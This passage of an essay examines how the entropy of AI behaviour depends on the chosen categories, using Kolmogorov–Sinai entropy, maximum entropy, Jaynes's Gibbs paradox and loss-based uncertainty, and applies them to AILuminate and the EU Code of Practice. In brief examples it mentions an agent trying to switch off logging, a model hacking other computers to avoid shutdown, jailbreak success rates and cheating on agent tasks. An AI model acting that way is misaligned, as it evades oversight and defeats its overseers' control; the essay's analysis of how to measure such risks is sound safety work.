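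Suppose one vehicle's speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 metres per second, and another's anything from 9 to 10. In steps of 1 centimetre per second, the slow vehicle has 200 equally likely speeds (7.6 bits of entropy) and the fast one has 100 (6.6 bits). An analyst might instead record each vehicle's braking distance, which is proportional to the square of its speed. If both slow down by 5 metres per second every second, the slow vehicle stops within 0.4 metres and the fast one in 8.1 to 10 metres. In steps of 1 centimetre, the slow vehicle now has about 5.0 bits and the fast one 7.6. The slow vehicle is therefore less predictable when the analyst records speed, but more predictable when the analyst records braking distance, even though each quantity determines the other. Using finer steps doesn't change either ranking, since each halving adds about one bit to all four figures.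 A similarity kernel could stop entropy from growing as the steps shrink, but the analyst would still have to choose the kernel's scale and whether to apply it to speed or distance.

### The highest rate over all partitions

In the late 1950s, Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai found a quantity for systems that change over time that doesn't depend on the partition. *Measuring Complexity in Cantor Dynamics* (Petersen, 2016) sets out the standard construction. An analyst divides the system's possible states into classes, records the class at each of n steps, and divides the entropy of the whole record by n. As n grows, the result approaches a fixed rate. *A Survey on the Classical Limit of Quantum Dynamical Entropies* (2007) describes this rate as a measure of how predictable the dynamics is "on the coarse grained scale". The *Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy* is the supremum of these rates over all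 partitions, meaning the smallest number that none of them exceeds.

For example, suppose an unknown number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each step doubles the number and drops any whole part, which deletes the first binary digit after the point. An observer who records only whether the number is below 1/2 learns one binary digit per step. Each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the entropy rate is 1 bit per step. The rule itself involves no chance. Petersen remarks that "entropy comes from coarse-graining", because the uncertainty arises from knowing only which class the state is in.

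A finer partition doesn't raise this rate. With 1,024 equal intervals, the first record reveals ten digits and each later one reveals one more. A thousand records therefore contain 1,009 bits, or 1.009 per step. The average approaches 1 as records accumulate, because the extra digits in the first record are counted only once. This result depends on the order of the limits. The definition in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) takes the long-run average before shrinking the cells. Shrinking them first would give an infinite total.

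A partition is *generating* if the full sequence of labels identifies the state, except for a set of states with probability zero. In the doubling example, the two halves form a generating partition because their labels are the number's binary digits. Kolmogorov and Sinai proved that a finite generating partition attains the supremum, so an analyst who finds one doesn't have to check the others.

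Generating partitions aren't unique, however. *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) points out that refining one with labels from other time steps gives another, and recommends the one with the fewest classes. Even that one may have no useful interpretation. Suppose the locked-car model answers the same request forever, with each response independent of the rest. Its entropy rate over texts is 2.75 bits per response. A theorem of Wolfgang Krieger, given in *Complementability and maximality in different contexts* (2018), guarantees a generating partition with at most seven classes, although there are eight texts. But its classes group whole sequences of responses, past and future, so a developer might be unable to tell from one response which class applies.

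The supremum also depends on the list of possible states. For the locked-car model, sorting by exact text reaches it, while sorting by harm gives only 0.34 bits per response. If the state also includes the millisecond at which each response finishes, the supremum rises to about 12.7 bits. *Eclectic Notes* reports that it is infinite for a random system with continuous values. A closed computer program with a fixed seed has a rate of zero, because it has finitely many states and must eventually repeat itself.

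According to *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013), Kolmogorov and Sinai instead wanted to measure how random a system is, and their definition also let them prove that some systems are different. Two systems that are identical apart from relabelling have the same Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, so tosses of a fair coin, at 1 bit per toss, can't be a relabelled version of rolls of a fair three-sided die, at 1.58 bits per roll.

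Donald Ornstein proved in 1970 that, for sequences of independent outcomes, equal entropy is also enough to make two systems the same in this sense. Suppose one model has four equally likely responses, while another gives one response half the time and four others an eighth of the time each. Both have 2 bits of entropy per response, so they count as the same system under the theorem. A developer would still want to know whether the response that comes up half the time is harmful. *Viscosity and Microscopic Chaos* describes the supremum as an intrinsic quantity of the dynamics and its probabilities, but the supremum gives the developer no reason to prefer one distinction to another.

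### Grouping states by what they lead to

Another approach merges two states only if nothing that happens later could distinguish them. *Causal states* are classes of histories, and two histories belong to the same class if each possible future has the same probability after both. *Bisimulation* applies a similar test to states. Equivalent states must have the same current label and, for every input, the same probability of moving into each class. This condition is lumpability with inputs added. In both cases, exactly one partition is the coarsest that passes the test, so the analyst has no choice at that stage.

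The analyst makes the choice earlier, when deciding what the labels record. To find the coarsest bisimulation for a system with finitely many states, an analyst groups the states by label, then splits any class whose members have different chances of moving into the current classes, and repeats this until nothing splits. Suppose the agent's log labels reading and editing "working" and running the tests "testing". The procedure then separates reading from editing, because different labels follow them, and ends with three classes. If the log labels every step "active", the procedure stops immediately with one class.

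Causal states depend on the observable in the same way. Suppose a chatbot settles on a formal or a chatty style at the start of each conversation, with equal probability, and refuses 10% of requests at random in either style. Once a reply has revealed the style, predicting the text requires two causal states, with an entropy of 1 bit, while predicting only refusals requires one, with an entropy of zero.

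*Observers, Symmetries, and the Hierarchy of Language Classes* (Buono, 2026) makes the dependence explicit. Each "observer" is a function that outputs some information about a string of symbols, and two strings are in the same class if the output is the same for both. An observer that outputs only a string's length groups 01 with 11, but one that outputs whether the numbers of 0s and 1s are odd or even separates them. The second observer groups 00 with 0000, but the first separates them, so neither partition is finer than the other. An observer that counts each symbol but ignores order gives a finer partition than both. Applied to actions instead of symbols, it would group runs A and B of the refund agent, because they contain the same four actions in a different order.

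Choosing the exact text as the observable wouldn't help much with a real language model. Almost any change to the conversation so far alters the probabilities of the next tokens at least slightly, so a test that requires identical predictions would merge almost no histories. An analyst could merge histories with similar predictions, but would have to decide how similar they must be. Similarity within a tolerance isn't transitive, as the bridge lengths showed, so choosing a tolerance might still not determine the classes.

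### Meaning depends on the context

Meaning is closer to what users care about, but whether two responses mean the same thing depends on what someone wants to do with them. Suppose a pharmacy assistant's model tells a patient to take one tablet in the morning and one in the evening half the time, and two in the morning the other half. Both answers use 60 tablets in 30 days, so someone working out how many to dispense can treat them as equivalent, which gives zero entropy. If two tablets at once would be an overdose, the answers belong in separate categories and the entropy is 1 bit.

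The meaning of a response also depends on the question. Suppose users are equally likely to ask whether a mixture of cleaning products is safe or whether it is dangerous. A model that always answers "Yes" has zero entropy over response texts, but its answers mean "safe" half the time and "dangerous" half the time, so its entropy over meanings is 1 bit. This is consistent with the rule that merging categories never raises entropy, because the partition by meaning splits "Yes" into two categories. The partition by meaning is coarser than the partition by question and response together.

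### Turning ignorance into a forecast

A developer with a new, untested system doesn't know the probabilities of its behaviours. Under the *principle of maximum entropy*, the developer would choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those consistent with what is known. If nothing is known, every category on the list gets the same probability, so the forecast itself depends on which categories are listed.

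Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* illustrates this with an object about which we know nothing. If the only question is whether the object is colourful, the principle gives a probability of 1/2. Now suppose "colourful" means red, blue or green, and the description has a separate yes-or-no entry for each colour. Seven of the eight possible combinations of answers contain at least one yes, so the probability becomes 7/8. If the description instead lists four exclusive possibilities (red, blue, green and colourless), the probability is 3/4.

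The choice of categories can also change a safety forecast. If a developer treats every category as equally likely, dividing behaviour into "harmful" and "harmless" gives harm a probability of 1/2. Dividing it into refusal, partial help, harmless compliance and harmful compliance gives 1/4, even though the developer has learned nothing new about the system.

Halpern and Koller ask whether a better method could avoid this. They define an inference procedure as a rule for selecting some of the probability distributions that satisfy a set of constraints. Its conclusions are the statements true of every selected distribution. Logical entailment is the procedure that selects all the distributions satisfying the constraints. A procedure is *representation independent* if its conclusions still hold after every faithful translation into another description. A translation is faithful if it preserves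 "or" and "not" and doesn't add or remove any logical implication between events.

They prove that when the constraints only state which things are certain, a representation-independent procedure can infer almost nothing beyond what the constraints logically entail. For an event that the constraints leave open, it can conclude only that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

The four exclusive colours show why. Suppose a procedure gives "colourful" some probability a, strictly between 0 and 1. We can faithfully translate "colourful" as "red", so red must also have probability a, and by the same argument so must blue and green. But we can also faithfully translate "colourful" as "red, blue or green", which must then have probability a as well. The three colours exclude each other, so 3a = a and a must be zero, which contradicts the assumption.

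When the constraints include other probabilities, such as "at least 1/4", the theorem allows a representation-independent procedure to add something to them. Halpern and Koller give one that changes "at least 1/4" to "at least 1/3" and otherwise adds nothing. They had claimed a stronger result in 1995, but withdrew it after Manfred Jaeger found that a procedure of this kind was a counterexample. But they also prove that no representation-independent procedure can assume by default that unrelated events are independent, as people constantly do.

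These theorems are about inferring probabilities from constraints, so they don't apply to the entropy of a known distribution. If 70% of objects are colourful, that figure is correct whether or not a description also lists the colours. The entropy over colours may be higher than the entropy over "colourful or not", but the two are compatible because they measure uncertainty about different things. Forecasts of 1/2 and 7/8 for the same event, however, contradict each other. The theorems are therefore a reason to doubt a forecast for an untested model, but not the four entropies of the locked-car model.

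Some researchers accept that the result depends on the categories. Jaeger's *Measure Selection* (1998) gives the example of someone who knows only that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9. The maximum entropy method then assigns life a probability of 0.5, or 0.75 if the description lists plant and animal life separately. According to Jaeger, Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská respond that the choice of description is relevant information, because an expert's decision to distinguish plants from animals may indicate how likely life is.

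Halpern and Koller partly agree with this, since a choice of language can reflect its designer's beliefs. But they also imagine two agents with different sensors who haven't observed anything yet. It would be odd for the agents to disagree about the distance to a tree merely because their sensors gave them different vocabularies, and odder still for them to swap opinions when they swapped sensors. A developer's incident form is often similar, in that its categories may reflect how the support team works rather than any evidence about how often the model causes harm.

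Halpern and Koller compromise by requiring the same conclusions only under a chosen class of translations. We might allow splitting "colourful" into red, blue and green but not translating "red" as "sparrow". The analyst chooses starting probabilities that agree under the permitted translations, then updates them by moving to the closest distribution that satisfies the new information. Halpern and Koller prove that the conclusions agree under a translation exactly when the starting probabilities do.

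Maximum entropy already passes this test for some translations. If an analyst splits "colourful" into three colours and "colourless" into black, white and grey, each side has three of six equally likely outcomes, so the probability of "colourful" is still 1/2. For uneven splits, the analyst has to fix the probabilities of the broad categories first. For example, a developer could assign probabilities to refusal and compliance, then divide the compliance share among languages. Adding a language then wouldn't make compliance look more likely. The developer still has to justify the original probabilities and decide which translations should leave them unchanged.

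Jaeger offers another method, which makes any selection rule representation independent. One drawback is that, with the converted version of maximum entropy, adding a conclusion it has already reached to the premises can change its other conclusions.

### Entropy as a property of a description

Physicists have argued for more than a century about whether entropy belongs to a system or to a description of it. The *Gibbs paradox* is a central case. When someone removes the barrier between equal volumes of two different gases at the same temperature and pressure, the gases mix and the entropy rises by the equivalent of 1 bit per molecule, however similar the gases are. If the gases are identical, the entropy doesn't rise.

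Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, argues that this jump is not a paradox. In his account, an experimenter picks a few large-scale quantities to observe or control, and entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with their values. Two experimenters who pick different quantities can both correctly assign different entropies to the same gas, with every atom in the same place.

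His example is argon that is, unknown to anyone, a mixture of two gases, A1 and A2, which differ only in that A2 dissolves in an undiscovered element, "Whifnium". Until someone discovers Whifnium, treating all argon as the same gas gives zero entropy of mixing and correctly predicts every measurement anyone can make. After the discovery, an experimenter can use Whifnium to build a piston that lets A2 through but blocks A1, so the expanding A1 pushes it. A second new element, which dissolves A1 but not A2, gives a piston that A2 pushes. For one mole of gas, half A1 and half A2, at 300 kelvin, the two pistons together can produce about 1,730 joules of work, the amount the new entropy of mixing predicts.

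Jaynes uses the extra work to answer the charge that his view makes entropy subjective. He observes that the number of fish someone catches is an objective fact, even though it depends on what that person knows about fish. Likewise, the work available from a gas depends on which differences the experimenter can exploit, but the gas's entropy isn't a matter of opinion once the quantities used to describe it are fixed.

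Suppose a coding agent writes one of two programs with equal probability. Both pass all the developer's tests and differ only on an input that nobody has tried. The entropy over test results is zero, which is correct for everything those tests can measure. Adding a test with that input would distinguish the programs and raise the entropy to 1 bit. Jaynes warns that someone who controls a quantity we have left out can produce what looks to us like a violation of the second law of thermodynamics. Similarly, an attacker who knows about the untried input could surprise the developer.

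Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, points out that a crystal of Rochelle salt has one entropy as a function of temperature and pressure and another as a function of temperature, strain and electric polarisation. He then raises the objection that the true entropy is the one that includes every relevant quantity. Jaynes (1992) answers that a physical system always has further large-scale properties that nobody has yet observed or controlled. For example, A2 might turn out to be a mixture of two gases, which a third new element could separate, and so on without end. McGlynn (2025) defends Jaynes's treatment and considers it largely forgotten.

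### Categories that track real structure

Not all physicists agree with Jaynes. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) defends Ludwig Boltzmann's definition of entropy, which applies to an individual system. Boltzmann's entropy is the logarithm of the volume of all the microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale as the system's actual one. For a large system in equilibrium, it nearly equals the entropy given by Gibbs's formula, which uses a probability distribution over arrangements. Away from equilibrium the two can differ, and the paper argues that Boltzmann's entropy, not Gibbs's, then matches thermodynamic entropy.

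Boltzmann's entropy doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities, but it does depend on the partition, because someone still has to say which arrangements "look the same". The volume of a class is the same kind of quantity that observational entropy adds to Shannon's formula. One reply is that the classes aren't arbitrary, because quantities such as pressure and temperature are connected by laws that hold no matter who measures them.

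That reply suggests a test for behaviour too. A category that tracks real structure should help predict things outside its definition. In the locked-car example, knowing the refusal class removes 0.21 of the 0.34 bits of uncertainty about harm. The arbitrary partition that put s1, s3, s5 and s6 in one class and the rest in the other has nearly the same entropy as the refusal partition (1 bit compared with 1.06), but it removes only 0.07 bits. By this test, refusal is the better category.

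Two versions of Claude Opus almost always gave the same refusal verdict, possibly because of standard templates or a separate filter. If either explanation is right, the distinction between refusing and answering reflects something in how the system works, and an analyst could discover it without caring about refusals. The distinction between harmful and harmless help seems less clear, since judges agreed much less about unsafe help than about refusals. Harm can still be the category that matters even if it is poorly defined.

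Jaynes could accept much of this, because he never held that every description is equally good. He expects a useful entropy only when the chosen quantities have reproducible connections, such as the one between a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. In 1965 he also rejected attempts to prove the second law by dividing up the microscopic arrangements artificially, arguing that the resulting increase in entropy came from the division and had no physical significance. He can also grant that A1 and A2 were different gases before anyone could separate them, since an experimenter chooses only which existing differences to track.

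People who believe that some categories are real can accept that a system may have several sets of them. For example, some laws relate a Rochelle salt crystal's temperature to its pressure, and others relate its strain to its polarisation, but neither set of laws is the crystal's one true description. They can also accept that a real difference may be irrelevant. A model might have a distinct internal mechanism for choosing between British and American spelling. Spelling would then be a better-defined category than harm, but that would be no reason to judge the model's safety by its spelling.

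## Which categories suit which safety decision?

If no partition is correct for every purpose, a developer can start with a decision and choose the categories it requires. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, argued that the right measure of uncertainty depends on how someone will use the knowledge. Once an analyst can list the available actions and their losses, those losses should determine the measure. A *loss* is a number for how bad an outcome is, given what the developer or user did beforehand.

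Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give the general formula. If L(x, a) is the loss when outcome x follows action a, uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve before the outcome is known:

H = minimum over actions a of [p1 L(x1, a) + p2 L(x2, a) + … + pn L(xn, a)].

Shannon entropy is the special case in which the action is to announce a probability for every class and the loss is log2(1/q), where q is the probability announced for the class that occurs. Announcing the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss, which equals the Shannon entropy. If the action is instead to guess one class, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess, the uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the most likely class. Few developers face the decision behind Shannon entropy, in which underestimating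 the chance of a typo is penalised as heavily as underestimating the chance of a weapon recipe by the same factor.

Whatever the losses, uncertainty defined this way is concave, so learning a fact never raises it on average. Some similarity kernels lack that guarantee.

### What foresight is worth

One reply in sixteen is harmful in the locked-car example. Suppose a harmful reply causes a loss of 100 if it reaches the user unreviewed, while a human review causes a loss of 2 and removes the harm. Sending every reply unreviewed has an expected loss of 100/16, or 6.25, per reply. Reviewing every reply has a loss of only 2 per reply, so the developer reviews them all, and the uncertainty equals that lower loss of 2.

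Part of that loss would remain even with perfect foresight. A developer who knew each reply in advance would review only the harmful ones, at an average cost of 2/16 = 0.125. DeGroot defines the information in an experiment as the expected fall in uncertainty, so foresight is worth 2 − 0.125 = 1.875. (The entropy over meanings is also 1.875 bits, but that is a coincidence.)

If fifteen replies in sixteen are harmful instead of one, reviewing everything is still the best policy, but it is now the right choice for nearly every reply. Knowing in advance which replies are harmful would save only 0.125. The entropy over harm is 0.34 bits in both cases.

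| Chance of harm | Entropy in bits | Best policy | Expected loss | Loss with foresight | Value of foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | Send all | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.098 |
| 2% | 0.14 | Either | 2 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 6.25% | 0.34 | Review all | 2 | 0.125 | 1.875 |
| 50% | 1 | Review all | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 93.75% | 0.34 | Review all | 2 | 1.875 | 0.125 |

Knowing in advance whether a reply will be harmful is most useful when 2% of replies are harmful, because the two policies then have the same expected loss. Entropy is highest when 50% of replies are harmful, where knowing in advance is about half as useful.

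The decision often doesn't require an exact figure for the loss from a harmful reply, which nobody can give. If one reply in sixteen is harmful, reviewing every reply is best whenever an unreviewed harmful reply causes a loss of more than 32, and foresight is worth 1.875 throughout that range. Deciding whose losses should count is harder, because a developer's own losses may not include harm to people who never used the system.

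### Outcomes that can share a class

Two outcomes can share a class if every available action has the same loss on both. Outcomes x and y contribute p(x) L(x, a) + p(y) L(y, a) to the expected loss of action a. If L(x, a) = L(y, a), this equals [p(x) + p(y)] × L(x, a), which depends only on their total probability. When this holds for every action, merging x and y changes neither the best action nor its expected loss.

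In the review decision, each of s1 to s7 has a loss of 0 if unreviewed and 2 if reviewed, while s8 has a loss of 100 if unreviewed and 2 if reviewed. The criterion therefore groups s1 to s7 together and separates s8, which is the harm partition. To apply it, the developer must know which losses are equal, but not how large they are.

A developer who only wants to choose an action can merge categories a little further. Suppose the wrong answer, s7, also wastes an hour of the user's time whether or not anyone reviews it. That adds the same amount to the loss of both policies, so it can't affect the choice between them. The developer would need a separate category for s7 only to forecast the total loss.

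One could go further and merge all outcomes that call for the same response. Weinberger (2026) groups messages this way in *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, and argues that two messages can have the same meaning only in the context of a decision. In one of his examples, a receiver cares only whether a string consists entirely of the letters P and Q. The entropy of the strings can grow without limit, while the information relevant to the decision stays bounded.

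That grouping works for a monitor that sees the label before acting, but it can mislead a developer who has to set a policy beforehand. Suppose a mildly harmful reply causes a loss of 3 if sent unreviewed, and a severely harmful one causes a loss of 100. Both are worth reviewing once someone recognises them. If 10% of replies are harmful, sending every reply unreviewed has an expected loss per reply of 0.3 when the harmful ones are all mild and 10 when they are all severe. The developer should skip reviews in the first case and review every reply in the second, but a single "harmful" class can't distinguish the two.

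### One label for two decisions

Suppose the developer can also offer each user help from a support worker, which incurs a loss of 1. Without that help, a refusal incurs a loss of 4, a partial answer a loss of 2 and a full answer no loss. This decision needs the three refusal classes. If the developer knows nothing about a reply in advance, the best policy is to offer help to everyone. The table shows how much knowing each label in advance would reduce the loss on each of the two decisions.

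| Label known in advance | Entropy in bits | Saving on review | Saving on support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.34 | 1.875 | 0.0625 |
| Refusal class | 1.06 | 1.75 | 0.125 |
| Harm and refusal class | 1.19 | 1.875 | 0.125 |
| Exact text | 2.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 |
| Arbitrary halves | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The arbitrary halves label puts s1, s3, s5 and s6 in one class and the rest in the other. It has about three times the entropy of the harm label, but it saves only about half as much on the review decision and nothing on the support decision. Exact text has 1.56 bits more entropy than the combined label and saves nothing extra on either decision.

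The combined label is the *common refinement* of the other two partitions, which means that two outcomes share a class only if they share one in both partitions. It serves both decisions, and a developer can build one for any number of decisions in the same way. But ten yes-or-no labels can produce 1,024 classes, many of them with hardly any examples. A common refinement may also lack the distinctions needed for a decision that nobody has thought of yet, which is a good reason to keep the original responses for relabelling.

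### Very rare catastrophes

Suppose each request has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The surprise would be 19.9 bits if it happened, but the entropy over "catastrophe or not" is only

0.000001 × 19.93 + 0.999999 × 0.0000014 = 0.00002 bits.

Adding this class to any of the locked-car partitions raises the entropy by about the same amount, which is too small to notice in an estimate. Even with 10,000 runs, the standard error of the 0.34-bit figure for harm is about 0.009 bits, more than 400 times the increase.

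The expected loss can still be large. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each request, and counts as a loss of 1 billion on a scale where a review counts as a loss of 2, the expected loss is 1,000 per request. At that probability, reviewing every reply would be worthwhile for any catastrophe with a loss above 2 million, provided that the review prevents it.

This calculation requires a probability that developers can rarely get from testing. To be 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million independent runs without one. Even then, the result would apply only to requests like those in the test. If the estimated probability is wrong by a factor of 100, so is the expected loss. That is a reason to set separate limits on the worst outcomes, as Rabanser and colleagues do for agents, instead of relying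 on any average.

### AILuminate's twelve hazards

AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, tests chatbots on 12 hazards. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) dates version 1.1 to 11 February 2025. MLCommons's draft jailbreak benchmark, v0.5, uses the same hazards.

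The hazards overlap, so they don't partition the responses. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a response endorsing violent crime against people of a certain race, which belongs under both "hate" and "violent crimes". The scoring avoids double counting by giving each response the hazard of its prompt. If a model responds to a prompt about defamation with help committing fraud, the failure counts under defamation. The 12 hazards therefore partition the prompts, and each response is labelled only as violating or nonviolating.

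Entropy calculated over hazard and label together would mostly measure the test's design. Each official test has 1,000 prompts for each of the 12 hazards, so the hazard alone contributes log2 12, or 3.58 bits, for every system. The benchmark instead uses entropy to measure the uncertainty in an evaluator model's choice between "safe" and "unsafe", which helps to set the threshold for flagging a response.

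Some classes also combine outcomes with very different losses. "Violent crimes" covers both genocide and battery, and "nonviolent crimes" covers both labour trafficking and vandalism. "Specialised advice" includes accurate medical advice that lacks a disclaimer. The overall grade depends on the percentage of violating responses, whatever their severity. Suppose that, in 12,000 responses each, one system omits 12 disclaimers and another gives 12 people usable instructions for a nerve agent. Both have a violation rate of 0.1%, which earns the top grade, "Excellent". The separate grades for each hazard would show this difference, but they wouldn't distinguish genocide from battery.

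A single overall grade also can't suit every buyer. Ghosh and colleagues class sexual content as a contextual hazard because it may be wanted in one product and unacceptable in a children's app. By the loss criterion, the children's app must put sexual content and harmless replies in separate categories, while the other product may be able to merge them.

### The EU Code and developers' frameworks

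The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, lists five broad types of risk and calls them "distinct but in some cases overlapping". It also names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model that hacked into other computers to avoid shutdown would fall under both loss of control and cyberattacks.

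In a list of risks to investigate, gaps matter more than overlaps, since the worst result of an overlap is that two teams study the same risk. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts included violations of fundamental rights in the main list, and human rights groups protested when a later draft moved these violations to a secondary category. The final list of four still omits them, but signatories must also search for other risks under the five broad types, which include fundamental rights.

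The Code handles severity more directly than AILuminate. Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm from each risk. They must also define risk tiers in their safety frameworks based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. These tiers are compulsory for the four named risks.

These tiers classify models, not responses, so they give no distribution over runs to calculate entropy from. Tiers suit catastrophes too rare to count, because a developer can test whether a model could help someone build a weapon without waiting for an attempt. But each company defines its own tiers, so the same model could fall into a higher tier at one company than at another.

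Classes based on severity may become more common. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks and is taking comments on it until 21 December 2026 (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*).

### What an "other" class hides

Any taxonomy that covers all behaviour needs a class for behaviour its designers didn't list. In AILuminate, that class is "nonviolating", which includes good answers and refusals, but also biased answers and dangerously wrong medical advice with a disclaimer. MLCommons acknowledges in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that a system could avoid every hazard while producing nothing useful.

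A change inside such a class leaves the entropy the same. Suppose 5% of an agent's runs fall under "other", and in the old version these are all formatting errors. In the new version, a fifth of them are attempts to switch off logging. The shares are still 95% and 5%, so the entropy is still 0.29 bits. Separating the two behaviours would add only 0.036 bits, but it would reveal that the agent tries to avoid oversight in 1% of all runs.

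Someone therefore has to read the responses in this class. If reviewers sort them into kinds, the Good–Turing method can also estimate the chance that the next run will show a new kind. If six kinds each appear exactly once in 1,000 runs, the estimate is 0.6%. This estimate holds only if future runs resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't cover behaviour that appears only under untested conditions. The Code requires signatories to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which can search for such conditions but may not find them.

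### The case for finer categories

The loss criterion gives the coarsest categories that are safe for a known decision, but developers often have good reason to record more detail, for example to detect changes between versions of a system. Finer categories can reveal a shift that coarser ones hide, though whether they need fewer runs to detect a shift depends on the shift.

Suppose the share of harmful replies rises from 1% in one version of a model to 2% in the next. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, needs roughly 2,300 runs of each version. The developer could instead divide harmful replies into ten equally common kinds and test each kind, with stricter thresholds to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. This takes about 1,600 runs of each version if the whole rise comes from one kind, but about 9,300 if it is spread evenly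 over all ten. The best approach is to test both the total and the separate kinds, which requires a slightly stricter threshold for each test.

Whichever categories the developer chooses, it should compare their probabilities rather than their entropies, because very different harm rates can have the same entropy.

The other reason is that failures with the same consequences can need different repairs. One harmful reply may occur because a filter missed an obvious request, and another because the user disguised the request as academic research. The two can share a category when the decision is whether to review replies, but they need separate categories when the decision is what to fix, because repairing the filter prevents only the first. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, attack techniques that worked against one system were often less effective against others, so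 a single failure rate would be a poor guide to repairs.

Finer labels are harder to apply, however, as the low agreement between judges on kinds of compliance showed. Labelling errors distort the measured rates of rare classes most. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a system with a true violation rate of 0.1% will appear to have a rate of about 1.1%, and most of the flagged responses will be harmless. Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error the largest source of error they have observed in AILuminate's scores, and warn that the error band around a score can span several grades.

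### Rules for reporting

Fixing the categories before seeing the results prevents an analyst from choosing the most convenient figure. AILuminate already does this for violation rates by publishing its standard and tying scores to a particular release. A fixed standard will eventually miss new behaviours, so its designers have to revise it. When they do, relabelling old responses under the new categories shows whether a change in the figure comes from the system or the standard.

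Reporting at several levels lets readers use the level that fits their decision. AILuminate gives an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, but each grade covers a range of violation rates. "Good", for example, means half to one and a half times the rate of a reference system. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the rates themselves. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it gives a 5.7% chance that a single attempt will break the safeguards against chemical misuse and a 6.2% chance for biological misuse. It also lists an 8.0% rate of cheating in runs on ordinary agent tasks.

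These rates are more useful than the corresponding entropies, which are the same for failure rates of 6.2% and 93.8%. With the class probabilities, readers can calculate the entropy, merge classes or apply their own losses, but they can't recover the probabilities from the entropy. For labels that overlap, such as refusal and harm, the report should give the count for each combination, because separate totals wouldn't show how many harmful replies were partial answers.

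Developers and evaluators already use all three rules in some form for failure rates, but for entropy the rules are only recommendations. AILuminate's results don't include the entropy of a system's behaviour, and the Code's examples of suitable risk estimates are scores and matrices of probability and severity. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that future versions of AILuminate could use finer measures, by replacing the yes-or-no label with a graded one, recording the hazard that actually appears in a response, and reporting results by jailbreak technique.

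Published probabilities should also be accompanied by the number of runs used to estimate them, especially for classes with no recorded cases. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failures, the 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 0.3%. For a service handling a million similar requests a day, that could mean 3,000 failures daily.
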